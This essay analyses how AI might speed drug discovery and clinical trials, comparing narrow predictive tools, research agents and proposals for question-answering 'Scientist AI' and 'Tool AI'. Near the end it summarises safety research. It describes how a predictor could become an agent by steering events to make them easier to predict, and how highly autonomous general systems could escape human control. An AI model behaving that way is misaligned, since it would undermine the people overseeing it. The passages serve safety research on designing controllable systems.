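IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, reports in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) that clinical development took a median of ten years in 2025. The median had fallen from ten years in 2022 to 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. The gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

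In 2012, Jack Scannell named the long rise in the cost of each new drug Eroom's law. The name is Moore's law spelled backwards, because computer chips had become cheaper at a similarly steady pace. Asimov Press describes the rise as a doubling about every nine years, after inflation. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review, describes it as an 80-fold fall in new drugs per billion dollars. Both figures come from a data series that ended around 2010, so they do not show whether costs have kept rising at that pace. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, but that count does not show how much each one cost.

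Rising failure rates explain only a small part of Eroom's law. If the share of drugs that succeed fell from 20% to 9%, the highest and lowest rates in Filipova and colleagues' figures, the cost of each success would slightly more than double. Most of an 80-fold rise must therefore come from spending more on every candidate. The review also attributes about 75% of development costs to drugs that fail. A prediction tool that eliminated all those failures would cut the cost per drug to a quarter, reversing two doublings, or 18 years of Eroom's law. Drugs would still cost about 20 times as much to develop as they did before the 80-fold rise.

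### Who does the planning

The company that owns the drug, called the sponsor, plans and pays for the trials. It often hires a firm such as IQVIA to run them. Doctors at dozens of hospitals find and treat the patients. Ethics committees and regulators decide whether each trial may begin.

Designing a trial involves fairly few decisions, but they are expensive to reverse, as Novo found after choosing too low a dose of liraglutide. Recruitment mostly involves small problems at many hospitals, such as staff being too busy to look for suitable patients. Companies have to commit to factories early, because waiting for the final trial result before preparing to manufacture keeps patients waiting too. The polio foundation avoided this delay by ordering its vaccine before it knew the trial's result. Committing early can be a harder decision for newer treatments. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in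 Orphan Diseases* notes that cell and gene therapies may cost much more to make than ordinary drugs, since they need specialised equipment and materials and very strict quality checks.

In Applied Clinical Trials, Brian O'Dwyer of IQVIA argues that sponsors now lose much of their time between trials, because managers take too long to decide which drugs to continue or because the staff and hospitals for the next trial are not ready. He thinks AI may be most valuable in coordinating the whole programme. IQVIA sells that kind of coordination, but the longer gaps between trials in its data are consistent with his explanation.

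Trials, manufacture and approval usually require one organisation to pursue a goal for about ten years, but with less replanning than Black's or Endo's laboratory work, because the order of the trials is known in advance. Many of the questions are narrow, such as how many patients a trial needs or which hospitals are likely to recruit them, but the decision to spend several hundred million dollars on phase 3 after an ambiguous phase 2 result is open-ended.

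### What faster discovery would save

Suppose a treatment takes 20 years, with eight for discovery and 12 for everything afterwards. If AI makes discovery *s* times as fast and leaves development alone, the total is

8/*s* + 12 years.

| Change | Discovery | Development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| Discovery 10 times faster | 0.8 | 12 | 12.8 |
| Discovery 100 times faster | 0.08 | 12 | 12.1 |
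| Discovery 10 times faster, development a third shorter | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |

The first tenfold speedup saves 7.2 years, and the next saves less than nine months. Shortening development by a third saves another four years.

The value of autonomy in discovery therefore depends on how good the alternative is. If a question-answering tool made discovery four times as fast, the treatment would take 14 years. An autonomous system that made discovery a hundred times as fast would deliver it 1.9 years sooner. If the tool made discovery only one and a half times as fast, the autonomous system would save more than five years. Once discovery takes only a year or two, more autonomy saves little time per drug unless it also shortens development.

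Twelve years may be an overestimate for development. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. With 7.5 years instead of 12, a tenfold speedup would cut the total from 15.5 years to 8.3. The saving is still 7.2 years, but it is a larger share of the total.

### More programmes and better candidates

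The 20-year calculation covers only one drug. In 2024 Amodei argued that medicine could be transformed in five to ten years even with a delay of about a year per drug, because AI could work on thousands of drugs at once. As with basic discoveries, running more programmes at once would produce more treatments, even if each took as long as before. That would benefit people with diseases that nobody is working on, whom the 20-year calculation does not count.

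The extra programmes would need patients, though. At current success rates, ten more approved drugs would require about 150 phase 1 trials, 70 phase 2 trials and 20 phase 3 trials, and enrolment is already one of the main sources of delay. Better candidates would ease this problem. If the share of drugs passing phase 2 doubled from 28% to 56% and the other rates stayed the same, approvals would double with no additional phase 1 or phase 2 trials.

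Running more programmes is the stronger of the two cases for agents, because a company with ten times as many candidates would need either far more people to plan the work or software to do some of the planning. Better candidates depend mainly on better predictions of what happens in patients, which a tool could supply. There is little sign of such predictions so far. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that AI-enabled drugs from small companies have passed phase 1 unusually often but have done no better than their peers in phase 2.

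### How quickly a good drug can prove itself

Amodei also expects AI to shorten the trials themselves. In 2024 he argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit and weigh it against side effects. He pointed out that regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and he thought two months would have been enough. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year.

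Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper, disputed this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Teslo distinguishes the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes. A company can be almost certain that its drug works and still have to recruit a thousand patients, ship vials to hospitals at the right temperature, and wait for the disease to run its course. The wait depends on the trial's endpoint, the outcome it measures. For a drug against ageing, the obvious endpoint is death, which could take decades.

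Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in older women. Researchers can test drugs on rats whose ovaries they have removed, and results in these rats predict human results unusually well. Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of about 58%. Yet this has not attracted companies to the field, and only two drugs for the disease remain in late-stage development. Because fractures are infrequent, a phase 3 trial still typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

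Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. For blood cancers, the FDA usually accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival or another outcome patients care about. It does so much less often for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment, which the study attributed to shorter trials. If trials stay slow, most new drugs produced by AI may be for diseases in which results come quickly.

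The osteoporosis case is strong evidence against the idea that confidence in a drug shortens its trials, but Amodei's written argument is about the size of the benefit. A drug can be very likely to work and still prevent only a modest number of fractures. Larger benefits do allow smaller trials, because the number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect. If one drug needs a trial of 1,000 patients, a drug with twice the effect needs about 250. If enrolling 1,000 patients takes 16 months, enrolling 250 at the same rate takes about four.

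The total time saved depends on the disease. If patients get better or worse within weeks, the trial could finish about a year sooner and take less than half the time. If the main measurement comes three years after the last patient joins, the trial shrinks only from 52 months to 40. Teslo acknowledges that a very strong effect can show up early enough to stop a trial ahead of schedule, but she doesn't consider this a general solution. Some side effects also take years to appear, however well the drug works. Amodei's prediction of one year is therefore plausible for some infections and fast-growing cancers, but much less so for diseases like osteoporosis or for ageing.

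Amodei and Teslo agree more about what to do. Both want better surrogate endpoints, which Amodei accepts are especially needed for ageing and brain diseases. He would also like regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, AI help in choosing doses, and simulated control groups that let trials recruit fewer patients. He warns regulators against "excessive skepticism" when a drug works very well. Teslo puts more weight on running many small early trials, because AI models need human data to predict what happens in people. She favours Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the sponsor only notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her this gets trials started about twice as fast as in the United States.

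Nearly everything on Amodei's list is a prediction that a non-agentic tool could make, but regulators would still have to trust those predictions. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should test such models against what happened to real patients, and should require a randomised trial when nothing else can settle the question. Technical progress may not be enough to change the rules quickly. According to Teslo, qualifying bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years of work, mainly because the data were scattered among companies, few people had a reason to pay for the work, and the approval process was slow and unclear.

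### What holds back a cure for cancer

Emilia Javorsky (2026) makes a broader objection to AI companies' promises in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*. She argues that data, regulation and incentives limit progress more than intelligence does. Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, but she has also run clinical trials and founded medical companies.

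Javorsky says that hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, so the records leave out much of the biology that an AI would need. The news site Transformer describes a gap that is even harder to fill. Measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Javorsky also objects that the FDA judges a drug mainly by its average effect, so one that works very well in 30% of patients may fail. Patients still can't get halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020, and she blames the poor profits from antibiotics. She also rejects the COVID-19 vaccines as a model for other diseases, because COVID-19 runs its course in about two weeks, while chronic diseases can take decades.

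She overstates parts of her case. She says that cancer mortality has stayed largely flat despite the growth in medical knowledge, but Amodei says cancer death rates have recently fallen by about 2% a year, which would reduce them by 45% over 30 years. The notes to *AI and Cancer*, a podcast interview with her, correct her claim that nobody has cured a complex chronic disease, citing cures for hepatitis C and some leukaemias.

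The failure figures also count against her main claim. If 77% of failed drugs fail for biological reasons, the main thing companies lack is knowledge of what will work. The cancer doctor Vinay Prasad agrees with her about the rules for early trials, but in *Why don't we have more cancer cures* he ranks a lack of scientific knowledge as the biggest problem. More intelligence might supply some of that knowledge, but only if somebody can collect the data.

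Javorsky wants more money for specialised AI tools that find drug targets, predict toxicity and match patients to trials. She also wants a national collection of cancer data and a non-profit to develop drugs that companies consider unprofitable. Her argument is a reason to make these reforms without waiting for superintelligence. It is weaker as an argument that autonomous AI would add little, since an agent might help to collect the missing data or coordinate the trials. Amodei has conceded part of the criticism, writing that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

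### The price of waiting

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and surgeons recently removed her ovaries. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she explains why she nevertheless hopes for delays in building superhuman AI.

One reason is that she doubts such an AI would cure cancer soon, because biological experiments and trials can't run at the speed of computers. She also thinks researchers have hardly begun to use the AI they already have. But her main concern is everything else that powerful AI would change. She describes how Anthropic initially stopped its Fable 5 model from answering most basic questions about biology, because it feared people would use the model to make biological weapons. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than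 older models. Days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. To Pierson, this showed that institutions are not ready for such rapid releases. "I will wait a little longer for a cure", she writes, if that lets society proceed more carefully.

Waiting for a more powerful AI still delays treatments, even when trials are slow. If an AI that makes discovery ten times as fast is available from the start, the same 20-year treatment takes 12.8 years. If the AI arrives two years late, researchers will have done two of the eight years of discovery without it. The AI does the other six years' work in 0.6 years, and the treatment takes 14.6 years, or 1.8 years longer. The delay is shorter if researchers have good tools in the meantime. With the tool that makes discovery four times as fast, they would finish discovery during those two years, and the treatment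 would take 14 years, only 1.2 years longer than if the more powerful AI had been available from the start.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how dangerous the faster route is, which we can't learn from medical history. Pierson has more to lose from a delay than most people, so nobody can fairly accuse her of ignoring patients. But she can accept the risk of a delay only for herself, and someone who already has advanced cancer may not be able to wait another year.

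## What AI has contributed so far, by degree of autonomy

AI has found a new use for an old drug and helped bring new molecules into late-stage trials. Nearly all of this came from programs that each answer one kind of question, which supports Pierson's point that people could do more with the AI they already have. Programs that plan their own work have so far produced laboratory results but no medicines, though they are much newer.

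### Predictors and designers

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished protein structures, most of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

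AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could have helped the captopril team, who had to guess the shape of ACE from a different enzyme. In 2023 researchers at Insilico Medicine and their partners reported using an AlphaFold structure to find a molecule that bound a liver cancer target. They needed 30 days and seven compounds, though the molecule was only a weak starting point. Chemists need many things besides a structure, so it is hard to say how much AlphaFold has contributed to any particular medicine. AlphaFold also usually predicts a single shape for a protein, so it may miss others that matter. Imatinib was selective because it bound a shape its designers had not considered.

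Antibiotic researchers have used AI to make screening more efficient. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT tested 2,335 compounds on *E. coli* in a conventional screen, and about 5% stopped it growing. They trained a program on the results and used it to score about 6,000 other compounds, most of them drugs or former drug candidates. Of the 99 high scorers they tested, 51 worked. One of these, halicin, which other researchers had studied as a diabetes drug, cleared a drug-resistant infection in mice. The program then scored 107 million more molecules in four days, and eight of the 23 that the team tested worked.

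In 2025 Collins's group used AI to invent molecules instead of choosing from existing ones. The programs generated more than 36 million candidates against gonorrhoea and MRSA, a drug-resistant staphylococcus, but many were very hard to make. Chemists managed to make only two of the 80 picked for gonorrhoea, and one worked well. For MRSA they made 22 of about 90, and six worked. The best candidate for each infection worked in mice.

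These programs predict which compounds kill bacteria in a dish. Such tests are cheap, so researchers have plenty of data to train the programs on. Predicting which compounds will cure a patient is harder, and even after a good prediction, someone still has to fund a trial. Halicin still hasn't reached patients.

The clearest medical success so far was finding a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020 the London company BenevolentAI searched its database of published links between genes, diseases and drugs for a drug that might keep the new coronavirus out of lung cells. Its researchers chose to target AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. The database held 378 compounds that block AAK1, of which 47 were approved medicines, and six of those blocked it strongly. From these the researchers proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill that also calms inflammation. In a British trial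 of 8,156 hospital patients, 12% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. The FDA approved it for COVID-19 in May 2022, 27 months after the researchers proposed it.

Each step of that search was a bounded question. Doctors were already trying other anti-inflammatory drugs, so someone might have reached baricitinib without AI, but probably later. Newer programs address the same kind of question for many diseases at once. TxGNN, from a Harvard group, ranks almost 8,000 drugs for about 17,000 diseases, most of which have no approved treatment. Somebody still has to pay for each trial, often of a drug whose patent has expired.

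### New molecules in trials

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used one program to rank genes that might drive the disease and another to generate molecules that would block the chosen target, an enzyme called TNIK. The company made fewer than 80 compounds and had a candidate in about 18 months. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. Each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is promising but could easily shrink in a larger trial. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reported the move to a large trial in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose.

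Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further ahead. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on immune signals. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, describes a phase 3 trial that compared it with deucravacitinib, an existing drug for the same target. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference partly to selectivity. Zasocitinib is over a million times more selective for TYK2 than for three closely related enzymes, compared with about 87 times for deucravacitinib. The FDA expects to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

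Zasocitinib is only partly an AI-designed drug, though people often call it one. The American companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it mainly with software that simulates the physics of a molecule binding to a protein, and used machine learning to search more widely. Insilico can therefore describe its own trial as the first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug, although zasocitinib entered phase 3 years earlier. Nimbus and Schrödinger used the software to solve the problem that had worried imatinib's critics, how to block one enzyme and spare its relatives. They did not have to find out whether the target mattered, because zasocitinib is a follower drug and Bristol Myers Squibb had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients.

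Other programmes have failed at that second task. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did no better than placebo in a 2023 trial. Recursion, an American company that uses AI to analyse pictures of cells, dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels in 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. These failures are consistent with Roland's finding that AI-enabled drugs have done no better than others in phase 2.

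People pursued the long-term goals behind all these drugs. Insilico took about seven years to get from the start of its fibrosis project to phase 3, and its software did not have to retain information about the project from one year to the next.

### Systems that propose what to test

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, takes a research goal in ordinary language and returns ranked hypotheses. Some copies of a language model propose ideas, others criticise them, and another runs a tournament that compares ideas in pairs. The system then revises the winners and repeats the process. It selects which ideas to develop, while people set the goal and choose what to test.

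José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the co-scientist a problem that his team had solved but not published. Some pieces of DNA spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses, and the team wanted to know how the same pieces got into very different species. After about a decade on this line of research, the team had concluded that the DNA can use tails from many different viruses. The co-scientist ranked that explanation first after two days. However, the team had supplied it with a 2023 paper of their own that already reported a large part of the answer, that this DNA takes tails from viruses. Comparing the two days with the team's decade also leaves out the experiments that proved the explanation.

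A test at Stanford avoided this problem, because nobody knew the result beforehand. Gary Peltz asked the co-scientist for drugs that might reduce liver scarring. He tested three of its suggestions and two drugs he chose himself on small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue. Two of the co-scientist's three reduced scarring, and neither of his did. Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert, but the test does show that it can give useful answers to a question like "Which existing drugs might work here?"

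FutureHouse's Robin, which appeared in May 2025, went further by using experimental results to decide what to propose next. Its developers chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. Robin searched the literature and proposed treating it by helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It also suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs. People ran the test, and Robin analysed the data and proposed another experiment to find out which genes the best drug affected. It then proposed a second set of drugs, of which the strongest was ripasudil, already prescribed in Japan for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months and tested the drugs only in cells in a dish.

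Robin therefore had some agency, since it changed its plan in response to evidence, but little autonomy in the laboratory, where people carried out every step. A scientist could have obtained the same plan from a question-answering system by asking about mechanisms, then tests, then drugs, and then sharing the data. With Robin, the scientist did not need to know which question to ask next. Black lacked this kind of help when he had 200 failed compounds, though Robin got a good result in its first round and never had to recover from years of failure.

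### Systems that run a long search

In Fortune, Anthropic's Jonah Cool contrasts AlphaFold with agents that work "across the scientific process". The Stanford computer scientist James Zou has built several such systems. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* describes his Virtual Lab, in which AI agents played a lead scientist, several specialists and a critic. The agents designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins that work like antibodies, and two of them bound to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. People wrote only about 1% of the words in the discussions, which is a poor measure of their control because a person can set the whole project's goal in one sentence.

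A larger test came in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving its Claude models 15 protein targets and asking for 30 small proteins to bind each one. The models chose where on the target to bind, ran existing design programs, improved the results over several rounds, and picked the final designs. People approved requests for network access and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific advice once the work began. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets.

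Between 23% and 35% of the designs worked, depending on the set-up, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. For one target, 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier human competition, and its top-ranked design beat that competition's winner. For another target, none of the 90 designs worked. Another model, Opus 4.8, found proteins that bind TNFα, which several widely used arthritis drugs block.

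It is hard to tell how much of this success came from autonomy. The models began with instructions of about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, so experts had put much of their knowledge into the project beforehand. The models could also use thousands of hours of computing time on expensive chips. The best hit rate came from runs that handled one target at a time, but those runs could also use more than twice as much computing time per target. Nobody gave a human expert the same computers and programs for a direct comparison. Anthropic expects that the models would get better results with experts guiding them.

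The designs are also a long way from treatments. Small binding proteins are not a standard kind of drug, and binding tightly is only the first requirement. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two companies that tested the designs, wants to connect general models that plan the work, specialised programs that design the molecules, and an automated laboratory that returns results. In this project, the results did not go back to the models for another attempt.

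### The enzyme search and the Copenhagen team

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in basic biology. It said the search had needed "only high-level direction" from its scientists (Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026)). The search was for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. These enzymes are already important laboratory tools, and bacteria often use them to defend against viruses.

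*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that AI agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. The team wrote one brief and gave the agents a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents found about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

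In the most interesting report, an agent took a detour to read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, and noted a repeating pattern that it could see "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic's scientists later found that the virus copies the repeats into a set of separate short RNAs. CRISPR also works with short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the new system does, and nobody has shown that the enzyme is active. The discovery is therefore at about the stage Ishino had reached with CRISPR in 1987, with some early experiments added.

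In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give the best argument that autonomy helped. Ordinary search software sorts DNA by features that people specify in advance, so it misses oddities they did not anticipate. Human experts can notice these, but there is too much data for them to read. Automatic monitoring in trials and laboratories has the same limit as the search software. An agent that examines whatever seems strange might have noticed more of the accidents that people ignored.

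Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, doubts that Claude made the discovery independently. He says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matches their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If the Copenhagen work influenced the search, the discovery is much weaker evidence of what agents can do alone. Otherwise, this may be another case of two groups reaching the same result independently, as happened repeatedly with CRISPR. Either way, if the two findings match, agents working alone were not essential, because a team of people who used Claude but directed the research themselves reached the same result.

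People could probably have done this search too, though it would have been slow and tedious. A biologist who spent ten minutes on each of the 3,564 partner families would need about 15 working weeks, much less time than Mojica spent on his repeats. But few biologists would spend 15 weeks on a search that might find nothing, while a search that takes one day can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed.

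### What autonomy added

| System | What it decided | Furthest stage reached | Could a person asking bounded questions have got there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | The predicted shape | Everyday use in laboratories | Yes, it only answers such questions |
| AI antibiotics | Which molecules to rank or invent | Mice | Yes |
| Baricitinib search | Which links to retrieve | Approval for COVID-19 | Yes |
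| Rentosertib programs | Which genes and molecules to suggest | Phase 3 under way | Yes |
| Zasocitinib software | Which molecules should bind | Phase 3 complete, FDA review under way | Yes |
| AI co-scientist | Which ideas to develop | Cells and laboratory-grown tissue | Mostly |
| Robin | Ideas, tests and the next step after results | Cells | Mostly, over several rounds |
| Claude protein design | Everything between the instructions and the final designs | Binding tests | Yes, if the person was an expert |
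| Claude enzyme search | Which tasks to open and which oddities to follow | First laboratory tests, function unknown | Probably, but slowly |

In the last four rows, the system supplied skilled labour as well as speed. Someone using protein design programs one question at a time has to know which program to run and how to judge its output, and Anthropic says this normally takes specialists days or weeks. An agent lets a laboratory without a specialist do the work. That could matter a great deal for neglected diseases, but it is not evidence that the agent can reach results specialists cannot.

 

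Autonomy is also easy to confuse with access to tools. *A Research Agent for All Biology* describes Biomni, an agent that works across all of biology and uses a library of resources that people can update. If such an agent outperforms a language model alone, much of the gap may come from the library. A person could also consult that library or connect it to a system that only answers questions.

### The case against autonomous AI scientists

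*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models and better software around them will not be enough to turn agents into independent scientists. The paper accepts that agents are useful "co-scientists" and makes an exception for mathematics, where a proof checker can find an error within seconds. In natural science, an experiment may take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

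Their first objection is that people still choose the problems, which is true of every system in the table. They worry that AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5%. But choosing a broad problem is rarely the hard part in medicine, since there are more medical problems than researchers can work on. Smaller choices matter more, such as Endo's decision to look for an enzyme blocker in fungi, and AI agents have begun to make choices of similar scope.

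They also point out that AI learns mostly from published papers, which leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge of laboratory workers. The history of drug discovery supports their point, since much of what Black's team knew came from failed compounds. In 2016, researchers trained a program on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals, and it chose conditions for making new ones better than experienced chemists did.

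A third objection is that AI systems tend to have the same ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models 102 scientific papers and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. Hypotheses from different companies' models were almost as similar as repeated answers from a single model. For the biology papers, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.6 distinct ideas, compared with 3.1 when each answer came from a different model. The experiment measured variety, not quality, and good scientists who read the same paper might also suggest similar next steps. Still, asking several systems is a poor substitute for asking people with different experience.

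These three objections apply about equally to a chatbot that only answers questions, so they give little reason to prefer tools to agents. The fourth differs because it concerns the ability to change a plan. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief in response to contradictory evidence in only 26%. Such an agent would have dropped compactin when it failed in rats, or kept altering histamine's ring for another four years.

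Anthropic's two results from August and September 2026 came from an enzyme search and a protein design project. Bisht and colleagues expect AI systems to discard odd results as noise, but the agent in the enzyme search stopped to investigate strange repeats that its brief did not mention. The protein project showed that agents can run a complicated design process for a day or two without losing track. However, the repeats did not contradict any of the agent's assumptions, and the protein design agents never received the laboratory results for their designs. Robin did receive its results and used them to choose the next drugs, though only for a couple of rounds. None of these systems has had to reconsider a strategy that it had followed for years, as Black did.

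Zou is more optimistic about agents. He says in *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (Armitage, 2026) that an AI agent already leads some of his group's projects, coming up with the idea, analysing the data and writing the paper with some supervision. He hopes that agents with better memories will learn from failed experiments, but he agrees that they still make mistakes and that people have to check their findings in a real laboratory.

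### Why it is too early to count medicines

Narrow tools have produced far more treatments that have reached patients than more autonomous systems have, but they also started earlier. Insilico's fibrosis project took about seven years to reach phase 3. At that pace, a project that began with a protein Claude designed in 2026 would reach phase 3 around 2033. No new molecule from a system like Robin, however good, could have completed normal trials by now.

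Even then, the small number of drugs will make comparisons difficult. About one in 15 drugs that enter phase 1 is approved. If agents put 12 drugs into trials and these succeeded at the usual rate, there would be about a 44% chance that none would be approved. Comparing how many candidates pass phase 2 would give an answer sooner and test whether agents choose better targets as well as better molecules.

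Researchers could get evidence faster by testing existing drugs. Ripasudil already has a safety record in people with glaucoma, so they could test Robin's suggestion in patients without first developing a new molecule. Baricitinib went from suggestion to approval in 27 months, but that was during a pandemic, when patients were easy to find and the outcome was clear within weeks. Dry macular degeneration usually gets worse over years, so even a correct suggestion would need a much longer trial.

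## Whether AI that only answers questions could deliver most of the benefit

It is too early to settle the question by counting medicines, so people on both sides rely on proposals, arguments and past cases. Some researchers have described the tools they would build instead of agents. Critics reply that such tools would be weaker than agents, would tend to turn into agents, or would lead to more deaths by delaying cures.

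### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a system with two parts. The world model generates theories about what caused a set of observations. It keeps many theories at once and gives each a probability, favouring those that are simple and fit the data. The inference machine uses all the theories, weighted by their probabilities, to estimate how likely a possible answer to a question is to be true.

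Researchers could then use these probabilities to choose the experiment whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. They would run it and add the result to the data, and the system would update its theories.

For example, suppose that in 1974 Endo had two equally likely theories about why compactin failed in rats. Either it did not lower cholesterol in living animals, or it worked but the rats made more of the enzyme to compensate. The probabilities in this table are invented.

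| Experiment and possible result | Probability if compactin does not work in animals | Probability if rats compensate | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the feeding test in rats; cholesterol falls | 5% | 5% | 0 bits |
| Feed compactin to hens; cholesterol falls | 10% | 70% | 0.30 bits |
| Measure the enzyme in treated rats; it rises sharply | 5% | 95% | 0.71 bits |

The uncertainty about a yes-or-no result with probability *p* is

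*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The expected information is the uncertainty about the result before the experiment, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if Endo knew which theory was true. For the enzyme test this is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, and one bit would settle the question. Repeating the feeding test would be useless because both theories predict the same result. Endo took two years to understand what was happening in the rats, and this calculation clearly favors testing their livers.

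An AI that only answers questions works only if somebody, or the system itself, has thought of the right theory. Bengio and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee this, and compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. They would give the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, but this would not have helped Black if nobody had proposed changing the side chain.

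Drug developers also want more than information. The chemists who developed imatinib had the wrong model of how the drug bound to its target. A system that always chose the most informative experiment might have had them correct the model first, when they only needed a better molecule. People would still have to weigh what an experiment could teach them against how much closer it would bring them to a treatment.

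### How agency could creep back in

Users could turn the system into an agent by always acting on its advice, but Bengio and colleagues also describe less obvious ways it could become one. A prediction can change the event it describes. For example, if a company cancels a drug because the system predicts failure, nobody will learn whether the prediction was wrong. If developers trained the system to be as accurate as possible over the long run, it could learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict.

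To prevent this, they would train it on a fixed set of data, with no reward for anything that happens in the real world. Users could ask for the probability of an event on the assumption that nobody will see the answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so people using it for drug discovery would have to keep the record of failed compounds and include it with each question, which is extra work but quite possible.

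Asking for a plan is riskier than asking for a prediction, because the plan most likely to succeed may include harmful steps. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second copy of the system estimate each answer's chance of harm and block any answer above a set limit. They also think a theory is unlikely to contain a hidden agenda, because the system assigns higher probability to shorter theories. Ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the system takes any data into account.

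Their 2025 paper is a research plan without test results, and they say these safeguards need more study. But its claim about medicine doesn't depend on all of the safeguards. A program that can compare theories and suggest experiments would be useful even if the strongest safety guarantees couldn't be achieved.

### Tool AI

Aguirre would allow AI systems beyond the one Bengio and colleagues propose. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and wants society to avoid building systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that this combination makes people so effective, and would therefore let AI replace them and escape their control. A system with only one of the properties is usually manageable. For example, a bidding program can act alone because it does only one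 thing, and AlphaGo can be superhuman because it plays only Go. Systems with two of the properties would need much more careful control.

Aguirre would therefore accept an automated laboratory that ran the same test all night, even though it has a lot of autonomy. He might also accept an agent that could only design proteins. Much of what agents have done in biology so far could fit within his limits if developers made the agents narrow enough.

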